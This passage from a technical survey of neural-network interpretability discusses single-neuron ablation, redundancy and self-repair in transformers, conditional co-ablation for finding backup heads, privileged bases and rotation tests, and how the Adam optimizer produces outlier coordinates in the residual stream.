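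Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be extreme for a particular pair. If the same neuron's activity is 5.5 on a true statement and 5.3 on its false partner, replacing it with a mean of 5 gives the true statement a dose of −4. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude from mean ablation. With resample ablation from a balanced pool, about half the random inputs belong to the same class and change the activity little, while the other half produce something like a full swap.

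Zero is a reasonable replacement value for a neuron that is normally inactive. The French neuron's activity is near zero outside French text, so setting it to zero on French text is roughly a swap, with a dose near −1. Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* when they ablated growing numbers of units in image networks. Those networks used ReLU, so their units output zero whenever they were off. Plotting a neuron's activity on the relevant inputs before choosing a replacement value shows whether zero is normal for that neuron.

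### A large effect on one Sudoku cell

Some single-neuron ablations have large and very specific effects. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time, and it filled in 97.5 percent of held-out grids correctly. They then looked for neurons in its final MLP layer that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left.

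For each neuron and cell, they averaged the neuron's activity separately for boards on which the cell had one possible digit, two, and so on. They then subtracted the highest of the other averages from the average for one possible digit. The difference was close to zero for nearly all pairs of neuron and cell, but 91 of the layer's 3,456 neurons each had a difference above 3 for one cell. Of the board's 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and the other ten had two.

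To test the neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 held-out boards on which two cells each had a single possible digit. They mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, then measured both cells in the same run. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 in the target cell and rose by 0.66 in the other. The probability of the target placement fell by 0.59. General damage to the model would have affected both cells, so this is strong evidence that the neurons act on their own cells.

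The ablation also helps separate what these neurons do from what earlier layers do. Before the final MLP layer, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine digits for its cell in 98.77 percent of cases. The neuron raises the logits of all nine digits by almost the same amount, so it makes the model fill that cell next but doesn't determine which digit goes there. A researcher who measured only the correct digit's lead over the other eight would probably have seen almost no effect from the ablation.

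These neurons are unusually easy to test. They sit in the last MLP layer, so no later layer can compensate when they are ablated. Where a cell had two neurons, the researchers ablated both. The model is also small and trained on a single kind of puzzle.

### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues tested their French neurons by setting them to zero on every token. The loss on French sequences rose by an average of 8 percent in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), but by only 0.2 percent in the largest (6.9 billion).

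The smaller figure shows that the larger model predicts French text almost as well without this neuron. But it doesn't show that the neuron does nothing, or that the model hardly uses the fact that a text is French.

Averaging over every token can hide a concentrated effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one help distinguish the uses of a token that occurs in several contexts. A similar neuron in another Pythia model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Most tokens in a French text may not require this kind of disambiguation. Suppose a passage has 500 tokens and an average loss of 2, and the ablation raises the loss by 0.2 on ten of them. The model's probability for the correct token falls by almost a fifth on those ten tokens, but the average loss rises by only 0.004, or 0.2 percent. Breaking the loss down by token would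 show the larger increase on those ten.

The larger model may also have more neurons that carry the same information. It has 43 times as many neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues found signs that larger models sometimes split a broad feature into narrower ones, each with its own neuron. Ablating one neuron would then remove only part of the model's information about the language of the text. Ablating the best ten or fifty French neurons together, and comparing the result with ablating the same number of random neurons, would help. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 0.2 percent is a large or small effect for one neuron in half a million.

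### Damage that overall accuracy hides

A similar problem with averages led to a disagreement about image networks in 2018. Morcos and colleagues asked whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the most important. For each unit, they found the class of image with the highest average activity, $\mu_{\max}$, and the average activity over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$. The unit's class selectivity was

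$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

This is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. (In most of these networks, a "unit" was a feature map, which is one filter's output across the whole image.)

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured its importance by how much the loss on test images rose. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, close to zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance.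 They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as textures or object parts.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class had the same number of test images, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points.

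The bed unit was not unusual. Ablating a single unit in the three plotted layers never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Ablating more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class. It did less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found. The two papers agree on the measurements but disagree about which measurement reveals more about a unit's role.

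Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because any disturbance will flip borderline images and some class will happen to lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by ablating random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activity, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. This hurt the worst-hit class less than ablating real units did. They also predicted which class each unit's ablation would hurt most, using only the unit's selectivity for each class, and were right 38 percent of the time, compared with about once in 365 for guessing.

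Neither study shows whether a network needs to learn selective units at all. Ablation is done after training, and a network that relies on selective units could perhaps have learned to do without them if it had been trained differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore penalized class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and sometimes perform worse with it. This can be true even if ablating the bed unit in a trained network makes that network much worse at recognizing youth hostels.

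### When either neuron is enough

In the four-neuron network described earlier, ablating one of two copies left the answer correct but halved the output *y*. In other networks, ablating one neuron may not change the output at all. Suppose a network outputs 1 if neuron A or neuron B is active, and both are active on a given input. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is still active, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

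The interaction between two neurons is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive interaction means that each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other. The interaction is zero if they contribute independently, and negative if the network needs both, because losing either one then does all the damage.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the joint effect among the neurons. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the neurons in the set $S$ are working. For *n* neurons, the Shapley value of neuron *i* is

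$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is equivalent to ablating all *n* neurons, restoring them one at a time in a random order, and averaging the change in output from restoring neuron *i* over all orders. In the example, restoring A first raises the output from 0 to 1, and restoring B then adds nothing. In the opposite order, B accounts for the whole increase. Both orders are equally likely, so each neuron's Shapley value is one half.

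| How the network uses A and B | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each adds one half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |

Shapley values give credit to redundant neurons that single ablations miss, but they are the same in all three cases. Only the single and joint ablations together show how the neurons combine. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because even 20 neurons form over a million subsets. Neuron Shapley, a method from 2020, averages a neuron's effect over many such subsets, but many of them leave most of the neurons ablated, which may put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs.

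Redundancy is common in trained networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes et al., 2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none, and that different units represented some of the same features. Leavitt and Morcos describe a replication of the 2018 selectivity result. Ablating units one at a time again suggested that selective units were unimportant, but ablating many together suggested that they helped. Leavitt and Morcos suspected that redundancy had distorted the single-unit results.

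How a network was trained affects how much redundancy to expect. Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random share of the units at each step, which encourages redundancy. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units passed the rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels got worse much faster than networks trained on real labels. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to one layer of their place classifier, ablating any single unit in that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class. We should therefore expect single-unit ablations to have small effects in a network trained with dropout, whatever the units do.

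A large layer has too many pairs of neurons to test them all. Zhou and colleagues instead used a greedy search, repeatedly ablating the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. But a greedy search can miss neurons that substitute for each other. If A and B are perfect substitutes, ablating either one alone does no damage, so the search has no reason to pick one of them first.

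### Compensation by later layers

In the example of A and B, both neurons are active all along. In a transformer, a later component can also change its behaviour when an earlier one is missing, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues observed it in 2023 between layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair partly to normalization and partly to a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Normalization rescales the residual stream before a layer processes it. If an ablation shrinks the stream from length 10 to length 8, the rescaling makes every remaining component 25 percent larger than it would have been without the ablation. Anti-erasure neurons are late MLP neurons that normally counteract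 the output of an earlier attention head. When a researcher ablates the head, these neurons counteract it less, which restores part of what the ablation removed.

The best-documented case involves attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads help write that name to the output, and eight backup heads can do the same. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the lead of "Mary" over "John" in such sentences. Removing all three name movers lowered the average lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

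### Searching for backups

A backup that does nothing until another component fails looks exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore compares the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing a set $S$ of components already known to matter. In the GPT-2 test, $S$ is the three name movers, and the candidates are the other 141 heads.

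1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$. Then ablate a candidate *u* by itself and record the change, $\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
2. Ablate all of $S$ and record the new logits, $z_S$. Then ablate *u* as well and record the further change, $\delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$.
3. Measure the size $\mathcal{E}$ of each change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities alone.
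4. Score the candidate by how much its effect has grown:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

The subtraction leaves only the importance that *u* gains when $S$ is removed, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. For neurons A and B above, with A as the known set, ablating B would have no effect while A is intact and its full effect once A is removed. The method needs two runs per candidate plus two shared ones, so the number of runs grows with the number of candidates, not the number of pairs.

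Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight known backups above the other heads. The results below give the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Score | Chance that a backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
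| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Serious damage in general does not explain why these heads become more important. To check this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that resembled the name movers in depth, damage caused and size of effect on the output. With the 16 closest matches in place of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Normalization does not explain the result either, since holding the normalization factors at their original values raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983.

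They also tested whether the heads the method picked out produce the repair. They removed the name movers again but held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so these heads could not respond. The lead of the correct name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held fixed instead, though the random-head figure varied a lot between runs. Adding the same eight top-ranked heads to the three name movers also gave a more complete account of how the full model reacts to losing the name movers.

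The evidence outside this well-studied case is weaker. Across twelve further tests, covering four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between growth in effect and measured repair was only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. The researcher also has to supply $S$, so the method doesn't help find the first component of a redundant pair if ablating it had no visible effect. All these tests used attention heads. The definition covers any unit that the researcher can remove, including a neuron, but a model has far more neurons than heads to check.

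### Repair, or a response that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components switch on when another component is ablated. They argue that the backups also respond to that component in the intact model, and that ablation only makes the response visible.

Two made-up networks show the difference. In the first, a neuron adds 10 to the correct answer's logit, and a later "counterweight" component always subtracts 40 percent of whatever the neuron adds. The total is 6, and ablating the neuron lowers it to 0. In the second, the neuron also adds 10 but nothing opposes it, so the total is 10. Ablating the neuron activates a backup that adds 4, so the total falls to 4. In both networks, ablation lowers the total by 6 and raises a later component's contribution by 4.

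The drop of 6 is the neuron's correct total effect if there is a counterweight, since the intact network never received the full 10. With a dormant backup, it understates how much the neuron contributes in the intact network. Fully ablating the neuron cannot distinguish these cases, but halving its output can. The counterweight would then subtract 2 instead of 4, while a backup that responds only to complete failure would still do nothing.

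This is roughly the experiment that Ahmad and colleagues ran. In each of their four models, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false judgement. They set these core neurons to a series of doses, and at each dose measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the correct verdict. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

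Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the core neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to them. A component with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-related heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

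On this account, some of the noise in earlier studies comes from the ablations. With zero, mean and resample ablation, the dose varies from input to input, and the further it falls below 1, the larger the apparent repair. Experimenters who don't control the dose will see compensation vary too, even if every component always responds by the same rule.

Other evidence suggests that many components in an intact model normally lower the logit of the token it predicts. Oskin added up each component's contribution to that logit in 18 models. The contributions against the prediction were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in favour.

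The results from GPT-2 small don't clearly favour either account. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together contributed 0.57 to the correct name's lead before the ablation and 1.68 after it, and that their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. So the backups were not fully dormant, and a standing response would produce a gradual increase. But backups with different thresholds could also produce one, and removing whole heads is a coarse way to vary the dose.

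Ahmad and colleagues tested one main task, chose components whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to read, and acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that switch on only after an ablation. The same model may contain both these dormant backups and counterweights, which are already active in the intact model. A researcher who finds a small effect can check for each by also ablating the later components in the intact model. Removing a counterweight should help the correct answer or at least change the output, while removing a dormant backup should have no effect unless the earlier neuron has also been ablated.

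## When a representation is rotated away from the neurons

Ablating a single neuron can have a small or puzzling effect even when no other part of the network compensates for the loss. The network may store a property along a direction that mixes many neurons, so that no single neuron carries much of it. This is more likely in parts of the network where the architecture creates no preferred axes.

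### Between two linear maps, any rotation will do

Suppose one matrix $A$ writes a vector $v = Au$ and another matrix $B$ reads it to produce $y = Bv$. A rotation is a matrix $R$ that preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose undoes it, so $R^\top R = I$. Inserting this product between the two matrices changes nothing:

$$y = BAu = B(R^\top R)Au = (BR^\top)(RA)u$$

A network with the weights $RA$ and $BR^\top$ therefore gives the same output on every input, but its middle vector is $Rv$ instead of $v$. So the outputs give no reason to prefer the coordinates of $v$ over those of $Rv$.

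Rotating the residual stream by a matrix $R$ doesn't change the output if every matrix $W$ that writes to it becomes $RW$ and every matrix that reads from it becomes $WR^\top$. Dividing a vector by its length is unaffected by rotation, but LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends slightly on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model without that subtraction and then rotated all its weights at random. Its test loss, about 3.02, changed by less than it varies between random seeds.

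An elementwise nonlinearity $\sigma$ removes this freedom, because a rotation $R$ can be moved past it only if $\sigma(Rz) = R\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. This condition fails for ReLU and a 45-degree rotation. Applying ReLU directly to $z = (1, -1)$ gives $(1, 0)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The rotated network therefore computes a different function. The only invertible linear changes that can be moved past ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, and neither mixes them.

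The neurons just after the nonlinearity therefore form a privileged basis, one that the architecture singles out. A researcher can still rotate $h$ after recording it, and $W_{\text{out}}$ could undo the rotation, but in general a layer of ReLU neurons could not have produced the rotated vector. This is a reason to expect features to align with these neurons, but not with the coordinates of the residual stream or of an MLP layer's output. That fits the hundredfold difference in circuit size that Arora and colleagues found between the two sides of $W_{\text{out}}$.

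A space without preferred axes can still have meaningful directions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that if a later matrix reads a property linearly, information about that property must lie in the same subspace in every context. To test the role of the linear readout, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear classifier in place of the final matrix. In some runs the classifier reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activity reached about 20 percent. A linear readout therefore favours fixed directions, but the argument gives no reason for those directions to line up with individual neurons.

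### Two features at 45 degrees

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

| *f*₁, *f*₂ | h₁ | h₂ | (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | (h₂ − h₁)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

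(A ReLU neuron can't output −0.71, but adding 0.71 to every value of $h_1$ fixes that without affecting any of the results below.)

The best threshold on $h_1$ predicts $f_1$ correctly in three of the four cases. No other rule using $h_1$ alone can do better, because $h_1$ is 0 both when the features are absent and when both are present. The same limit applies to $h_2$, which can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). A linear probe on both neurons is always right, since their sum is proportional to $f_1$.

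Ablation is just as misleading. Suppose later layers read the two features as in the last two columns. Replacing $h_1$ with its average, 0, turns both readings into $(f_1 + f_2)/2$, so they no longer distinguish $f_1$ alone from $f_2$ alone. Replacing $h_2$ with its average, 0.71, leaves both readings at 0.5 whenever the features are equal. Either ablation damages both features, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network doesn't separate them. By contrast, ablating the direction (0.71, 0.71) removes $f_1$ and leaves the reading of $f_2$ intact.

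Rotation leaves the two feature directions at right angles, so it cannot create overlap between them. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlap between feature directions rather than by how many features a neuron responds to.

With more dimensions, a rotated feature becomes much harder to see in any single coordinate. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates. If a feature points in a random direction, each coordinate accounts for an average of 1/768 of its squared length, or 0.13 percent, and even the largest typically accounts for only about 1.4 percent.

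### Comparing neurons with random rotations

A researcher can test whether the neurons of a layer are special by repeating the single-neuron analysis on random rotations of the same activity.

1. Record the layer's activity as a matrix $H$, with one row per input and one column per neuron.
2. Fill a square matrix with independent normal random numbers and make its columns perpendicular and of length one. With the signs fixed suitably, this gives a uniformly random rotation $Q$.
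3. Run the whole analysis on $HQ$, including the search for the best column and the choice of cut-off.
4. Repeat with many rotations, and see where the neurons' score falls among the others.

If the axes are arbitrary, the neurons have a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring all of 99 random rotations. For an ablation, the random-direction control that Zhou and colleagues used serves the same purpose.

Rotating a layer's activity vectors preserves the distances between them and everything a linear probe on the whole layer can recover, so any difference in score between single neurons and rotated directions must come from the choice of axes. If both score equally well, the property is easy to find along many directions, and a good single-neuron score is no evidence that the neurons are special. If both score equally badly, only a probe on the whole layer or an intervention on a direction can show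 whether the property is missing or spread across many neurons.

Differences in scale can bias the comparison between neurons and randomly rotated axes. If one coordinate is 20 times larger than the rest, a random rotation mixes it into all the new coordinates, where it obscures smaller signals. The neurons may then score better because they keep the large coordinate separate. Standardizing each neuron before rotating reduces this problem. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, also excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token, because their very large activity had inflated the results.

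### Two studies of image networks

Two well-known studies compared neurons with rotated directions and drew opposite conclusions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the held-out images $x$ that most activated a unit, and then for those that scored highest along a random direction $v$:

$$x' = \arg\max_x\ \phi(x)\cdot v$$

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that scored highest along random directions in $\phi(x)$, the layer's activity on image $x$. They used a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. The top digits for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for a given unit or random direction also looked related to one another.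 Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. They judged the images by eye, without a score, and illustrated the digit result with four units and four random directions.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured the match between units and concepts. They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, for a total of 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they marked the places where its activity was in its top 0.5 percent and compared this region $M$ with the region $L$ labelled as a concept:

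$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activity of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation. The rotated layer was just as useful for classification, because undoing the rotation recovers the network's original output. If $f(x)$ is the layer's original activity, $r = Qf(x)$ the rotated activity, and $g$ the rest of the network, then $g(Q^\top r) = g(f(x))$.

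Both results can be right because top images and IoU measure different things. The images that score highest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, and Bolukbasi and colleagues later found the same with sentences in BERT. But a direction whose top ten images all show dogs can still be a poor dog detector. Suppose dogs cover 1 percent of the image area, a unit marks 0.5 percent, and only a twentieth of the marked area shows dogs. The unit's IoU is then 0.025/(0.5 + 1 − 0.025), or about 0.017, which is below the cut-off. Szegedy and colleagues showed that related top images are not evidence for a privileged basis, while Bau and colleagues showed that the units in one layer matched named concepts better than random directions did.

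The 80 percent figure is the drop in the number of distinct concepts matched. The number of units that match a concept may have fallen less, because several units that match the same concept count only once. A direction that tracks a concept outside the 1,197 doesn't count at all. Bau and colleagues also compared the units only with random rotations, so some other basis might match the concepts even better.

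There is some evidence that the axes help image networks perform well. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks to classify small photographs while either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks that matched the axes were more accurate than those that avoided them, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. They interpret this as support for the idea that nonlinear activation functions make some axes more useful than others. However, their measure of alignment also depends on the population as a whole, so avoiding the reference may have pushed networks away from useful information as well as from its axes. The matching networks may also have learned from the reference as if from a teacher.

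### Adam and the residual stream

In practice, the residual stream's native coordinates do slightly better than random rotations, and a few of them take unusually large values. In the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. A feature along a random direction would instead spread over all the coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3 percent, of its size on each.

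To measure this without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2\Big)^2}$$

If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates for one token would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured value was far higher. After a random rotation of the same activity, it was almost exactly 3. (A value of 3 in the native coordinates would not have proved that they were arbitrary, because features with normally distributed activity would also produce it.)

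Removing the axis-dependent part of LayerNorm did not lower the kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all its layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values now appeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation, and the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. When every layer had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. The model evidently did not need them, so they seemed to be a side effect of training, with the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause.

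Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m_i$, and squared gradient, $v_i$, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}.$$

Adam's first update, after the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, is close to $-\eta$ times the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 0.1), Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the weights are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.05, 2.19) and Adam again moves along (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), so the choice of axes changes Adam's step. Ordinary gradient descent would move along (3, 0.1) either way.

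*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured this effect by fitting a matrix to data. Rotating the starting weights changed the matrix Adam fitted by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result by no more than rounding error. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs did not affect Adam's solution.

Experiments on language models support the link with the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) followed up the earlier work in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, which compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent. Caples explains that gradient descent neither discourages alignment with the axes nor favours it over the many other possible directions. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Its optimizer computes Adam's averages in a rotated basis, which sharply reduced the kurtosis and effectively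 eliminated the outliers.

Other studies rotated the weights more broadly and found that the choice of axes did affect training. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of their parameters, and that rotating all the parameters together did more harm than rotating each layer separately. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports significantly worse training for a rotated GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. These results are compatible with the harmless rotations of the residual stream, because rotating all the parameters mixes weights from unrelated parts of the network, whereas the earlier experiment rotated only the activity passing between layers.

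*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that removing outlier coordinates significantly lowers performance on downstream tasks. But zeroing such a large value also makes normalization scale up the other coordinates, so a large drop in performance is weak evidence that the removed coordinate represents a particular feature.

De Varda and colleagues ran the random-rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models. For each target, they used training examples to pick the coordinate that correlated best with it, then measured the correlation on held-out examples. When the targets were the coordinates of another model, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was slightly higher in the native basis for all 12 pairs of models. Native coordinates also correlated better on average with grammatical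 properties, word meanings and recordings of human brain activity. In Pythia models, the gap between native and rotated coordinates grew from about 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 at the end.

They also searched for the rotation that best matched the targets. It beat the native basis by a wide margin for model and feature targets, and by less for the brain data. A single rotation worked about equally well for all 16 tasks, which is not very surprising given that the tasks involved only 23 separate targets and each model has hundreds of coordinates to assign to them. Still, the result shows how much a search restricted to native coordinates can miss.

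The axes a model uses also seem to be largely interchangeable. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted fixed rotations midway through models the size of GPT-2 small. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the choice of rotation made no difference to quality. The concept frames of two ordinary models trained from different seeds were about 90 degrees apart, as expected for unrelated frames. Many of Oskin's runs failed to converge, including four of nine ordinary ones, and his averages exclude them. His result is compatible with the slight agreement between models that de Varda and colleagues found, because a small statistical preference for certain axes would barely change these angles.

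### A defence of single neurons from neuroscience

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that the responses of single neurons can reveal a brain's algorithm. A population of neurons could carry the same information after any rotation, but some rotations are better for brains than others because firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy.

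With the two features above, the average total squared activity is 1 when each neuron represents one feature. It is still 1 after the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, so a penalty on squared activity favors neither code. But the rotated code contains a negative value, and adding 0.71 to $h_1$ to remove it raises the average to 1.5. If activity must be nonnegative, the code with one feature per neuron therefore has the lower penalty.

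The result depends on how the features occur together. If $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, the rotated code has no negative values, so it needs no shift and uses exactly as much energy as the aligned one. Whittington and Dorrell state the general condition as sufficient "square-ness" in the distribution of the inputs, which roughly means that the features must vary independently enough for the extreme combinations to occur.

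Whittington and Dorrell also give an example in which single neurons reveal the algorithm. A small ReLU network has to report whether two inputs differ, as in the four-neuron network described earlier, but a third input also separates the two answers by a distance $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is large, the network uses the third input and needs only two kinds of neuron. When $\Delta$ is small, it has a separate neuron for each of the four cases. Single-neuron responses therefore show which solution the network has learned. The original study attributed the switch to which solution the network learns faster, but they show that differences in energy cost can also produce it. Single neurons are informative here because the two candidate solutions are known and predict different responses. A researcher who didn't know the candidates could still mistake a general algorithm for a list of cases.

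How much of this applies to a language model depends on the layer. The argument is most plausible for MLP neurons with ReLU, whose activity is never negative. In the gated layers of many newer models, a neuron's activity is a product that can have either sign, so the argument from nonnegativity fails. The elementwise product still singles out the neurons as a basis, though. The energy limit is also weaker in language models because they are commonly trained with a penalty on squared weights, and Whittington and Dorrell note that squared penalties are the only kind that doesn't break rotational symmetry by itself. The argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, where values can have either sign and no nonlinearity acts on them. Adam is the better explanation for the slight alignment found there.

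Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as far from proven, especially for vision, where nobody knows the underlying algorithm. Robinson (2025) reports that whether networks develop specialized neurons like those in the brain depends on how they are trained, not strictly on their architecture. The type of data may matter too. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the tuning of individual neurons is arbitrary in brains and artificial networks. De Varda and colleagues report that, in later results from that work, the native axes of image networks and perceptual cortex come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do. They suggest that language may require the same units to serve grammar, meaning and reasoning at once, but they have not tested this. The work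 also compares image networks with elementwise nonlinearities to the residual streams of language models, so the difference may come from where the researchers read the activity.

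## When many features share the same neurons

However a layer's features are rotated, it can't have more of them at right angles to each other than it has dimensions. A network may have to represent far more features than that. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which can probably recognize the names of more people than it has neurons (about 5 million). One way to fit them in is superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions.

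### Overlap and recoverability

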